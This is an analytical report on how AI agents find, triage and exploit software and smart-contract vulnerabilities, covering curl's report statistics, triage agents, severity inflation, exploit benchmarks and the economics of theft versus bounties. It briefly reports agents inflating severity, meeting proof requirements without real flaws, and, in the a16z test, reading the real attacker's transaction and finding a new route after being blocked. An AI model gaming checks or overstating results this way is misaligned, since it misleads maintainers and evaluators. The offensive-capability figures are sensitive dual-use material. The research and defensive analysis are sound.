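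The unreviewed share is growing too. On 8 October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000 of them, roughly a fifth. Less than four weeks later it had nearly 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews, and the reviewed share had fallen to 17%. Reviewing a random sample of 400 unreviewed findings would be enough to estimate what share of them are valid, to within about five percentage points, and would take a small fraction of the effort the firms have already spent.

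The firms never saw nearly two thirds of the reports that maintainers had received by November, so the 94.2% does not measure the overall quality of what maintainers receive. Anthropic labels these unreviewed reports as possibly including false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, that service is for projects already able to keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

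### curl's reports, from invention to excess

The curl project's maintainers have published their own verdicts on incoming reports for longer than Anthropic has. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examines one of the invented reports he used to receive. The function named in it did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the sender's model had made up the debugger output. Everything in such a report looks like evidence, so a conscientious maintainer has to try to reproduce the flaw before rejecting the report.

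Early in 2026 Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to the Linux news site LWN. He suspected that people were sending invalid reports for the bounty, which paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. By having a model write the report, a sender could try for the bounty with almost no effort and leave the maintainers to check the claim. The bounty had ended by 1 February 2026.

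The reports improved within weeks. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, dates the change to March, when curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne after a period of taking reports through GitHub. By late April, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15% to 16%, slightly above its 2024 level. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, when the rate was already more than double that of earlier years.

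The improvement may not be due only to the end of the bounty, because curl had also moved its reporting twice and the models had become better at nearly the same time. Removing the money may well have driven off people who sent reports without checking them. It did not reduce the number of reports, because many people kept searching curl for flaws with no prospect of payment.

The latest shares that Stenberg gives come from different months, and he gives none for invented reports beyond saying that they are almost gone:

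| Verdict | Reports to curl earlier in 2026 | OSS Scanner's 45 findings, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 15% to 16% (April) | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | about 43% (average for the year so far) | 80% |
| Neither | about 40% (what remains) | 9% |
| Invented | "practically gone" since spring | none mentioned |

The 40% in the table is a rough remainder, because it combines an April figure with an average over a longer period. It probably includes duplicates and behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, which Stenberg says people often report as a flaw.

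The gap between 11% and 15% may be due to chance. With only 45 findings, five confirmations would be plausible for any true rate from about 4% to 24%. curl has also adopted the stricter standard that Stenberg wanted, so some of the 36 "ordinary bugs" might have received a CVE record a year earlier. The rise in ordinary bugs from 43% to 80% is too large to be chance, though the stricter standard must account for part of it. Stenberg concludes that the findings were high quality but that the scanner far too often labeled them vulnerabilities.

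The one finding he describes as completely wrong recommended replacing curl's correct behaviour with a worse alternative. A maintainer who trusted the other 44 findings and merged the suggested patches without much thought would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

#### Two other scans of curl

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an earlier scan, in May, of about 178,000 lines of curl's code, which produced five reports of vulnerabilities. According to VulnCheck's later summary, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to establish a rate, but together with the November result they suggest that outright errors became less common during 2026.

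In late August, AISLE sent curl's maintainers 29 reports. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that the maintainers accepted six within days, all of low severity. They therefore confirmed at least six of the 29 (21%), but Fort does not say what happened to the other 23. His post advertises AISLE's code audits, but the maintainers decided to accept the six.

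Just before AISLE's search, Stenberg had posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Neither result contained false positives, but both tools had missed the six flaws that AISLE then reported. Three weeks later an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported the high-severity flaw that curl repaired in October. Her report included a complete, reproducible demonstration, and Stenberg says the security team confirmed the flaw within hours.

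#### What a finding costs to judge

A maintainer who knows the code can sometimes dismiss a report about an invented function in minutes, but most reports take longer. Stenberg puts the work at hours to days per issue and observes that better reports need more time. When a report accurately describes a strange interaction between two options, maintainers have to work out whether any real program could run into it. The curl maintainers therefore became busier as the reports became more accurate.

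His slides also include an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each took $128,000 of an engineer's time. That is about 9 cents per finding for the scan and $36 for the review, excluding repairs. The example doesn't include how many of the findings were real.

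Searching curl for vulnerabilities has been productive despite the rejected reports. According to Stenberg, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November. If the April confirmation rate held all year, the maintainers assessed more than 500 reports to confirm those 81.

### Using agents to check findings

Agents could do some of the checking if people are too slow to check everything. The security team at the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, runs many agents at once on the code the network depends on. Some propose possible flaws and try to demonstrate them. Others check the results independently and remove duplicates.

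Most of the programme's candidate bugs turn out to be wrong, duplicates or out of scope. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) says that finding bugs took surprisingly little of the team's effort, and that most of the effort went into separating real bugs from convincing false ones. The programme has found real flaws and has published one, CVE-2026-34219, which the software's developers have fixed. It was in gossipsub, a component that Ethereum's client programs use to pass messages to one another, and it allowed someone elsewhere on the network to crash a client.

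The team accepts a candidate only if it comes with a self-contained test that somebody else can run on the real software and see fail. Even so, three kinds of misleading proof keep appearing:

- The program crashes only in a debug build, a version with extra checks that developers use for testing. The version that users run carries on.
- The test feeds a function a value that no outsider could get that far, because earlier code would reject it.
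- A mathematical proof about the code succeeds, but it proves something that would be true whatever the code did.

In each case the agent has met its requirement without showing that there is a flaw. The foundation's team also considers whether an attacker could reach the flaw in a normal set-up and compares what the attack would cost with the harm it would do to the network. A person makes the final decision.

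Baxevanis declines to publish the team's acceptance rates because they would reflect the code more than the method. Almost no reports survive the checks in heavily audited code, while more survive in less explored code. The base-rate example supports his reasoning, but without the rates outsiders can't tell how well the agents perform. He does cite a figure from another project, in which an Anthropic agent wrote tests for Python software and produced about a thousand reports. After ranking and expert review, about 86% of the reports in the top group were judged valid, which is again a measure of precision after checking.

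#### What the filter throws away

A filter can improve precision by rejecting more alarms, so its value depends on how many real flaws it discards. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) measured both by giving agents alarms from static analysers and asking whether each described a real vulnerability. The main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a planted flaw. Between them, four analysers flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4 in a scaffold called SWE-agent, reduced that share to 6.3% for about 15 cents per program.

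The researchers then gave the same agent 1,411 programs that did contain flaws, and it wrongly dismissed 314 of them, or 22%. It dismissed only 1% to 2% of the flaws that let an attacker insert commands into a system or its database, but 77% of the cases of weak encryption and 84.5% of those of weak hashing, a related technique for protecting data such as passwords.

Xiong and Zhang found that the agent sometimes dismissed these weaknesses as lapses in good practice that no attacker could exploit. That is defensible for a toy program with no secrets to protect, and curl's maintainers reject reports on similar grounds, but it would be a serious mistake in a bank's software. The agent also sometimes assumed protections that did not exist, which is a mistake in any program.

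Half of the benchmark's programs are vulnerable, so the filter looks more precise there than it would be in ordinary use. About 93% of the findings the agent kept on the benchmark were real flaws. At the same error rates, filtering the 116 findings from the 10,000-function example would leave about 12 real flaws and 6 false ones, a precision of 66%. Filtering would also lower recall from 80% to 62%.

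On real code the results varied. Xiong and Zhang took 50 alarms from five C and C++ projects, using versions too recent for the model to have seen in training. The agent recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of the 28 real ones. When it couldn't explore the code in steps, the same model recognised only 8 of the 22. On 50 alarms from Java projects, GPT-5 in another scaffold, OpenHands, recognised 93% of the false alarms, but 30% of the alarms it dismissed were real. The 22% is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws an agent would discard in a particular project. These models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

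The two experienced programmers who labelled the C and C++ set initially disagreed on 7 of its 50 alarms. A filter can't score much higher than the rate at which the people labelling the alarms agree with each other.

The software company Elastic built a system of AI agents to triage the reports that outsiders submit to its bug bounty programme. The programme received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Triaging a typical report costs about $2, including a second review that challenges every conclusion. On 764 reports with known outcomes, the system's conclusions matched those of Elastic's engineers 85% of the time.

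That overall agreement rate doesn't show how well Elastic's system recognises valid reports. If only 15% of reports are valid, as at curl in April, a system that rejected every report would also agree with the engineers 85% of the time and would be useless. Elastic's system presumably does much better than that on the valid reports. Elastic also adjusted its rules using its full collection of more than 3,300 reports. If the 764 were among them, the system was tested on reports already used to adjust it, and the agreement rate may overstate how well it would do on new ones.

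If an agent only decides which findings a person reads first, wrongly dismissing a real flaw may mean that someone sees it a few days late. An agent that closes reports automatically may leave the flaw in place for years, recorded as already reviewed, so Xiong and Zhang advise against automatic dismissal.

### Inflated severity

A finding can describe a real vulnerability but overstate its severity. By May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 1,587 of them (90.6%) were valid, but that reviewers agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094 (62.4%). Nearly a third of the valid findings deserved a lower rating. Counting these as errors along with the invalid findings raises the error rate from 9% to 38%, about four times as high.

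In its own projection, Anthropic applied the lower figure, 62.4%, to the 6,202 findings the model had rated high or critical and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove to be that severe. This is more cautious than quoting the model's own ratings, but it again assumes that the unreviewed findings are as accurate as the reviewed ones.

Baxevanis has noticed that agents raise a flaw's severity rating to match how dramatic their own write-up sounds. People also exaggerate severity. Over the past few years, curl's maintainers could quickly judge more than 90% of submissions to be below high severity, and Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem. Bounties encourage exaggeration by paying more for severe flaws. Models may have learned the habit from public vulnerability reports, although nobody has shown that this is the cause.

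OSS Scanner gave its curl findings comparatively low severity ratings, with 44 of the 45 rated low and one medium. The maintainers reduced the medium one to low and decided that most of the others didn't deserve a rating at all. OSS Scanner had a separate category for ordinary bugs, in which it sent curl 23 more findings, so it didn't have to overstate a bug as a low-severity vulnerability in order to report it. But it evidently distinguished bugs from vulnerabilities differently than the maintainers did.

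Assessors sometimes rate a flaw's severity differently because they know different things, not because anyone is exaggerating. A maintainer knows how people use the software, which can make a serious-looking memory error harmless or a minor one dangerous. Even curl's maintainers are partly guessing, because they can't see the thousands of applications that include their library. Anthropic's ledger lists the ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer side by side where they exist, so two people can correctly count different numbers of "critical" flaws depending on whose ratings they use.

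Exaggerating severity does harm even when every reported flaw is real. Maintainers usually deal with the most severe reports first, so an exaggerated report can delay fixing a more dangerous flaw that someone described modestly. If most reports marked "high" turn out to be minor, maintainers will stop paying attention to the label.

### Duplicates

A duplicate is a true report of a flaw the maintainer already knows about. It takes nearly as much work to triage as the original, because somebody has to understand the report before recognising the flaw. Two agents may describe the same error in different words, or trigger it through different parts of a program.

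In its November update, Anthropic lowered three of the ledger's totals, including the number of reports it had sent to maintainers. It explained that many reported findings duplicated its other findings. It also stopped counting some that it had withdrawn. According to VulnCheck, entries marked as duplicates had risen from 2 to more than 1,600 since 8 September, and withdrawn entries from 245 to 419. Over the same period, the share of findings judged valid had risen from 91.4% to 94.2%, which VulnCheck found odd.

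The ledger's definitions explain most of this. Duplicates count as valid, so marking more of them doesn't lower the rate. The ledger labels a finding a "duplicate" only when it matches another of Anthropic's own, and the company handles bugs that outsiders already knew about separately. The increase in duplicates therefore mainly shows that Anthropic had recorded many of its own findings twice and had sent some of those repeats to maintainers. VulnCheck instead took it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Some withdrawn entries are retracted findings or known issues, while others only reflect an edit that created a new entry.

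The totals that fell included direct reports but not reports sent after the firms' review. This suggests that the firms had been catching duplicates that Anthropic missed when it wrote to maintainers directly. Duplicates made up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries in November. If they are as common among the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic has not already removed them, there are closer to 30,000 distinct findings.

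Duplicate reports within one organisation are fairly easy to prevent. The Ethereum Foundation's team checks each candidate against a running list of problems that are already known, fixed or rejected. Baxevanis says that without the list, the agents kept finding and reporting the same closed issue.

Separate organisations find it harder to avoid duplicates, because they can't see one another's unpublished reports. A researcher who finds a flaw in a popular library can't tell whether others have already reported it under embargo. Stenberg says curl gets the same kind of duplicates that Linus Torvalds complained about. Researchers can now search curl's public issue list for flaws below high severity before they send a report.

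## Whether attacking smart contracts with agents pays

False findings are a much smaller problem for a thief than for a maintainer, because an agent can test each one on a private copy of the blockchain. The thief's main expense is searching, mostly through contracts with no usable flaw. Manuel Aráoz, in his case for leaving DeFi, assumes that searching costs little compared with the money it brings in. In an October 2025 test on real contracts, an agent took 6% more in simulation than it cost to run, and it would have made no profit without two of its finds.

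### What SCONE-bench measures

That test was part of a project on SCONE-bench, a benchmark that Xiao and colleagues published in December 2025. The benchmark contains 405 contracts that thieves attacked between 2020 and 2025. An agent receives a contract's source code and data such as its balances, and has 60 minutes to write a program that makes money from the contract on a private copy of the blockchain. With up to eight tries per contract, ten models together succeeded on 207 of the 405 (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

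The models' training data may have included descriptions of many of these attacks. On the 34 cases from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19, for at most $4.6 million. Two cases accounted for 92% of that money, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each. Opus 4.5 alone took $3.7 million from 13 of the 20 cases it was eligible for, including $3.5 million from a single flaw. GPT-5 exploited the same flaw for only $1.12 million because it attacked fewer of the affected contracts.

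The project found that the amount an attacker could take depended on how much money the contract held at the time, and had almost no relationship to how complex its code was.

None of these totals is a profit, because the researchers chose contracts they already knew were vulnerable. The same is true of CyberChainBench, where Huang and colleagues had AI models attack 200 past cases. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in simulation at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $478 in all, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at 37 cents per case. Building an attack is evidently cheap once someone has pointed to the flaw, but a thief also has to pay to search the contracts that turn out to be sound.

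### The sweep of 2,849 contracts

To include that cost, Xiao and colleagues tested agents on contracts with no known flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts deployed between April and October 2025 on Binance Smart Chain, a blockchain similar to Ethereum. They kept the 2,849 that were recently traded tokens with public source code and at least $1,000 available for trading. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each made one attempt on each of these, and both found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476 in fees.

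An attacker's expected profit per contract is

*p × V − c*

where *p* is the chance that the search finds a usable flaw, *V* is the average amount taken when it does, and *c* is the cost of searching one contract. In GPT-5's sweep, *p* was 2 in 2,849, or about 0.07%, *V* was $1,847 and *c* was $1.22. Revenue was therefore $1.30 per contract, and profit was about 8 cents. The entire sweep made $218.

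Small changes to the two finds turn the profit into a loss or multiply it:

| What the attacker collects | Result after $3,476 in fees |
|---|---|
| Both flaws, as in the simulation | $218 profit |
| Only the larger flaw (about $2,500) | about $1,000 loss |
| Only the smaller flaw (about $1,200) | about $2,300 loss |
| Half of the total, after losing some races to rivals | about $1,600 loss |
| Both flaws, with the larger at its June peak (nearly $19,000) | about $16,700 profit |

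Two finds are also too few to estimate the true rate of flaws precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.24 to 7.2 finds per sweep of this size. If each find brings in $1,847, the expected result is anywhere from a loss of about $3,000 to a profit of about $9,900. Even if the true average is exactly two, an attacker repeating the sweep would find one flaw or none about 40% of the time.

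The $3,476 covers only model fees, and the simulation had no rivals. On a public blockchain, automated traders watch for profitable pending transactions. They can copy one and pay for their copy to go first, so a thief may find a flaw and still lose the money to a trader. Other people can also find the same flaw independently, as happened with both flaws in the sweep. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging a rescue for the first, an anonymous researcher recovered the funds and returned them to their owners. Four days after the agents found the second, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

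A successful thief then has to turn the proceeds into spendable money. The theft is visible to everyone, exchanges may freeze the funds, and launderers charge fees. The agents also started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, far more capital than most thieves have. If rivals, laundering and other losses took more than 6% of the revenue, the sweep would have lost money.

Other omissions make the sweep look less profitable than it could be. Its filters were simple, and an attacker with better ones would spend less on sound contracts. Models are also becoming more efficient. Across four generations of Claude models, released over about six months, the amount of text a model needed to process and write for a successful exploit fell by roughly two thirds. However, nearly all of the sweep's cost came from unsuccessful runs, which may not have become cheaper at the same rate.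 Xiao and colleagues call the result a proof of concept that profitable autonomous exploitation is "technically feasible". That is fair, but the sweep doesn't show that an attacker could earn a regular income this way.

### The May 2026 update

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reran SCONE-bench with 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, which was after the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, each within eight tries, and took $35 million in simulation. The next best model took about $20 million. Mythos Preview led largely because it was the only model to succeed in every case.

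This is a large improvement on late 2025, when the best model succeeded on 13 of 20 later cases. It is unclear how much more profitable attacks have become, because Cheng and colleagues don't give the cost of running the models and didn't repeat the sweep of contracts with no known flaws. The eight tries also raise the cost. At GPT-5's prices, eight runs on each of the 2,849 contracts would have cost about $27,800, and an attacker would have needed 15 finds of average value to recover it.

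Cheng and colleagues calculate that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. If revenue kept growing at that rate from $35 million, it would pass the $148 billion that CryptoSlate gives for all of DeFi within nine months. It would reach the benchmark's limit even sooner, because a model that already exploits all 12 cases can improve only by taking more money from each.

### Why BlockSec's agents took nothing

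Two months before the update, agents in BlockSec's test had failed in all 110 attempts to exploit 22 recent attacks. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | SCONE-bench update | BlockSec's test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 12, reported after 1 January 2026 | 22, from after mid-February 2026 |
| Where the cases came from | DeFiHackLabs | ClaraHacks and BlockSec's own archive |
| Models | Mythos Preview and other Claude models | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 |
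| Tries per case | Eight | Mostly one |
| Time per try | 60 minutes in the original design | Six hours |
| Best result | 12 of 12 | 0 of 22 |

Mythos Preview is much stronger than the five models that Peng and colleagues used, but this can't be the full explanation. Opus 4.5, which is older than all five, had already exploited 13 of 20 later cases on the original SCONE-bench in a sixth of the time per try.

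The number of tries explains some of the gap. An agent that succeeds one time in eight has about a 66% chance of solving any one case in eight tries, but with bad luck it could fail all 22 of BlockSec's cases at one try each. The same agent could therefore plausibly score 65% in the first test and zero in BlockSec's. Five agents all scoring zero is harder to explain this way, even though they faced the same 22 cases. Xiao and colleagues also found that extra tries help recent models less than they helped older ones.

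The information and tools given to the agents probably matter more. SCONE-bench gives an agent the contract's code, balances and trading data at the start, along with a tool that finds the best way to exchange tokens. BlockSec's agents had to collect the blockchain data and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves.

*Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, from a16z crypto, the crypto arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, tested GPT-5.4 on 20 past attacks that worked by distorting a price. These are among the harder attacks to build. With ordinary tools, the agent exploited 2 of the 20. With written guidance that the researchers had drawn from the same 20 attacks, it exploited 14. It identified the flaw in every case where it failed, but sometimes gave up on a correct plan because it had underestimated the profit. It gave up less readily when the researchers lowered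 the required profit from $10,000 to $100.

In *Beyond Detection*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave their agents even more help, including the type and location of each flaw and a library of audit reports. The agents built working exploits for 94% of 104 contracts from a standard research collection.

a16z crypto also found a way for such tests to go wrong. In its first run, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 10 cases out of 20, but it had looked up later blockchain data and studied the real thief's transaction. After the researchers closed that route, the agent found another one in a case where it was stuck. Any test on past attacks is open to this problem if the agent can reach later data, and Cheng and colleagues don't describe a check for it in the SCONE-bench update. The sweep of 2,849 contracts is safer evidence, because nobody had yet published an attack for the agents to copy.

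The choice of cases may also matter, but nobody has compared the difficulty of the two sets. Without that comparison, the published results can't show whether Mythos Preview would succeed on BlockSec's 22 attacks, or whether Opus 4.6 failed there because of the cases, the single try or the missing material. Both teams have released their test software, so someone could run one model on both sets of attacks with the same number of tries, varying only the material it receives.

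The evidence so far suggests that by May 2026 the strongest model could exploit many recently attacked contracts when given well-prepared data and several tries. A professional thief would prepare the data and pay for the extra tries. BlockSec's result of zero better indicates what someone could have done in March 2026 with a general-purpose coding agent and little preparation.

### Where attackers and honest searchers break even

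An honest researcher can run the same search as a thief but usually earns only a fraction of the money at risk. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, estimated how this gap affects the incentive to search. They built an agent, A1, and tested it with six models on 36 past attacks. It succeeded on 26 of them, taking $9.33 million in simulation, and 92% of that came from one case.

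Their calculation assumes that one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw and that a scan costs $3. A thief and an honest researcher have the same tool, so each wins the race to a flaw half the time. The thief takes the contract's full value *V*, while the researcher receives a bounty of 10%. The expected profits per scan are:

- thief: 0.001 × *V* ÷ 2 − $3
- honest researcher: 0.001 × 0.1 × *V* ÷ 2 − $3

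The thief breaks even when a vulnerable contract holds $6,000, and the researcher when it holds $60,000. If only one contract in 100,000 is vulnerable, these break-even values rise to $600,000 and $6 million. Gervais and Zhou argue that the gap widens over time because whoever succeeds can spend the earnings on more searches. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 scans, while the bounty for reporting the same flaw pays for about 3,300. They warn that attackers could dominate unless bounties approach the full value at risk or defensive searches cost about a tenth as much.

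The ratio between the break-even points is more certain than their dollar values. Gervais and Zhou describe $3 as a high-end cost for a run of OpenAI's o3-pro model, but elsewhere they give its average cost as $3.59, which would raise the break-even points to about $7,200 and $72,000. The formula also assumes that a scan always finds the flaw if there is one. Because o3-pro succeeded in only 54% of its runs, correcting this would raise both points. The ratio would remain ten to one as long as attackers and defenders have the same costs and chances of success, because it then depends only on the 10% bounty.

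The later sweep is a rough check on these assumptions. GPT-5 found usable flaws in 0.07% of contracts, close to the assumed 0.1%, for less than half the assumed cost. By Gervais and Zhou's method, a thief with those results who won the race to half the flaws would need an average of $3,476 per flaw to break even. The flaws were worth $1,847 on average, so the sweep would have lost money.

The estimate describes a problem mainly for contracts between the two thresholds, where a thief has a financial reason to search for flaws but a bounty hunter does not. Searching is profitable for neither of them below $6,000 and for both above $60,000, although the thief can still afford to search more. Flaws are rarer in well-audited contracts, so the range is higher for them and could include contracts holding millions of dollars.

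The honest researcher in this calculation is a bounty hunter. A contract's owner could lose the contract's full value, and can search for flaws before launch, when nobody else is competing to find them. On the same assumptions, a $3 scan is worth buying for any contract that will hold more than $3,000, provided that the scan would catch any flaw and a thief would otherwise have exploited it.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) lists costs that this comparison leaves out, from validating each finding to releasing the repair. Gervais and Zhou acknowledge omitting human triage. If every scan produced one finding that cost $36 to review, as in the Contrast Security example, the owner's threshold would rise from $3,000 to $39,000. An owner can avoid most of this expense by reading only findings with a working exploit, but will then miss flaws that today's agent can't exploit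 but next year's can.

Speed also affects the defender's chances. Gervais and Zhou could measure how long 19 of the flaws had existed before the real attack, and half had been there for more than 24 days. They write in their summary that a defender's chance of success falls from 86–89% with immediate detection to 6–21% after a week's delay. This comparison exaggerates the effect of delay, because the first range is the chance that the agent finishes in time, while the second also requires it to find an exploit. When both are required, o3-pro's chance falls from 46.5% to 21%, which is still a good reason for projects to scan continuously.

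### Whether bounties can outbid theft

If both vulnerable contracts found in the sweep of 2,849 had offered a 10% bounty, someone who reported the flaws instead of exploiting them would have spent the same $3,476 in fees to earn $369. But the developers of the first contract didn't answer messages, and Xiao and colleagues found no way to contact those of the second, so there was no one to pay a bounty.

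Suppose a larger project has a contract that holds $1 million, and it pays $100,000 to anyone who reports a serious flaw. A thief who has an even chance of getting the money out, and keeps 60% of it after laundering, would make $300,000 on average, ignoring the risk of prison. A bounty would have to be more than 30% of the contract's value to beat this on money alone, and few projects would want to promise that much.

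Most researchers would not steal the money, so the bounty only has to make their search worthwhile. On Gervais and Zhou's assumptions, $6,000 per flaw is enough, however much the contract holds. A project could therefore offer a fixed minimum instead of a percentage of the contract's funds. This would be expensive for a project whose contract holds $20,000, but trivial if it holds $1 million.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a model in which honest experts and criminals race to find the same flaws, and each person's chance of winning depends on how much effort everyone makes. A higher bounty for severe flaws persuades the experts to search harder, so the criminals win less often even though a theft is worth as much as before. The model covers ordinary software, whose maker repairs a flaw after a criminal first uses it. Such a repair can't protect a contract that nobody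 can change and that loses all its money in one transaction.

Defenders can also discourage attacks by reducing what attackers expect to earn. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) derives how strong a defence must be for an attacker to do best by not searching at all. Its strength must exceed *v × r ÷ c*, where *v* is the value of the attack, *r* is how productive the search is and *c* is what the search costs. Better models raise *r* and cheaper ones lower *c*, so a defence that deterred attackers last year may no longer be enough.

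*When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make flaws harder for agents to find. It spreads a contract over several blockchain addresses while keeping the source code public, so an agent has to work out how the parts fit together. In tests on 387 previously attacked contracts, the system reduced the share of flaws that three agents correctly identified from 23.5% to 6.6%. If a thief's finds fell in proportion, revenue from the sweep of 2,849 contracts would drop from $1.30 per contract to about 36 cents, well below the cost. But the flaws would still be there, and bounty hunters without the project's help would also have more trouble finding them.

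The other option is to lower the value of an attack. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, Schneier (2025) repeats his view that smart contracts are "a dumb idea" because a human process is a security feature. A contract that held large withdrawals for human review would limit what a thief could take, even through a previously unknown flaw. But honest users would also have to wait, and they would have to trust the reviewer.

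## Whether the same tools build attacks, and who uses them

Turning a flaw into an attack usually takes longer in ordinary software than on a blockchain, because the attacker also has to get past the system's defences. In May 2026 the strongest model could turn about half of a set of known flaws in Chrome's code into attacks, while generally available models almost never could. By the autumn, investigators had confirmed that people were using AI agents to break into companies. It is much less clear how often attackers use agents to find new flaws rather than to exploit known ones or steal passwords.

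### Building exploits for known flaws

Two benchmarks from May 2026 test whether a model can write a working exploit when given a flaw that developers have already fixed. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses only flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome and Edge. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers V8, the Linux kernel and 161 other open-source projects.

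| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 in V8 | 898: 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel, 520 in other programs |
| Help given | Source code, a short description and the patch | Source code, a description and a proof of concept, but no patch |
| Usual protections | On | Off in the main test |
| Limit per attempt | 300 steps | Two hours |
| Attempts per flaw | Three in each version of the test | One |
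| Who judges success | A program | A program, then an AI judge that checks whether the model used the intended flaw |

Claude Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws in the standard test and 16 in a version where the scaffold urged it to keep going. Cheng and colleagues report that it reached full code execution on 21 flaws across the two versions. The eight publicly available models exploited none in either version, though GPT-5.5 exploited one when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold. These models usually got partway. In the standard test, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the flaws and Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24. A model's proof of concept is therefore poor evidence that it can also build the exploit.

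Full code execution in this test roughly amounts to control of one browser tab, so an attacker would normally still have to escape Chrome's sandbox.

Much of the help ExploitBench gives comes from the patch, and attackers get the same help from any published fix. The benchmark is therefore a realistic test of the danger to people who haven't updated yet, but it tests zero-day attacks poorly.

Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per attempt in the standard test. Three attempts at each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws, so even an honest researcher could profit if nobody else had claimed the reward.

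People had already published exploits for these flaws, so the model may have learned from them. But memory can't explain its most impressive result, an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose published exploits were unreliable. Lee had privately discussed the same plan with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Wang and colleagues then switched the usual protections back on and retested the flaws that each model had exploited:

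| Model | Exploited with protections off | Also exploited with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |

With the protections on, Mythos Preview's benchmark score fell from 17% to 5%. Most real systems have these protections, so 5% is the more realistic figure for a single two-hour attempt. An attacker with more time would do better. In a longer trial with protections off, Mythos Preview was still adding successes well past the two-hour limit, while Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within half an hour.

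One exception to Mythos Preview's lead was the Linux kernel, where GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12. With protections on, the counts were 8 and 3. Wang and colleagues consider the kernel the hardest of the three targets, partly because a failed attempt gives the attacker little information about what went wrong.

Some of the low scores reflect a model's persistence or willingness more than its ability. Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks on safety grounds. These tests ran without the companies' safety filters. With OpenAI's filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

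The models also found flaws they had not been told about. Mythos Preview captured the secret 226 times, but in 69 of those it used a different flaw from the one in its instructions. GPT-5.5 did this in 90 of its 210 captures. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the first. The programs were old versions, so some of these may have been known flaws from the models' training data.

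Neither score is the share of exploitable flaws that a model can exploit, because nobody knows how many of ExploitGym's 898 flaws are exploitable at all, and fuzzers found many of them. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of flaws. With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws (9%) but 18 of ExploitBench's 41 (44%). ExploitBench draws on a public tracker of V8 exploits, so people had probably already shown that many of its flaws were exploitable. It also gives the model the patch and three attempts.

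Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on both benchmarks itself, though Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts for theirs. Wang and colleagues say that on ExploitGym, Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions that the other models did not, but Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical. Only Claude judged whether Mythos Preview's exploits used the intended flaw, and in a trial against human experts, Claude wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that used a different flaw. At that rate, about five of the 157 successes would be mistakes. None of this comes close to explaining the gap of 157 to 15.

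### Newer models, and the difference between finding and exploiting

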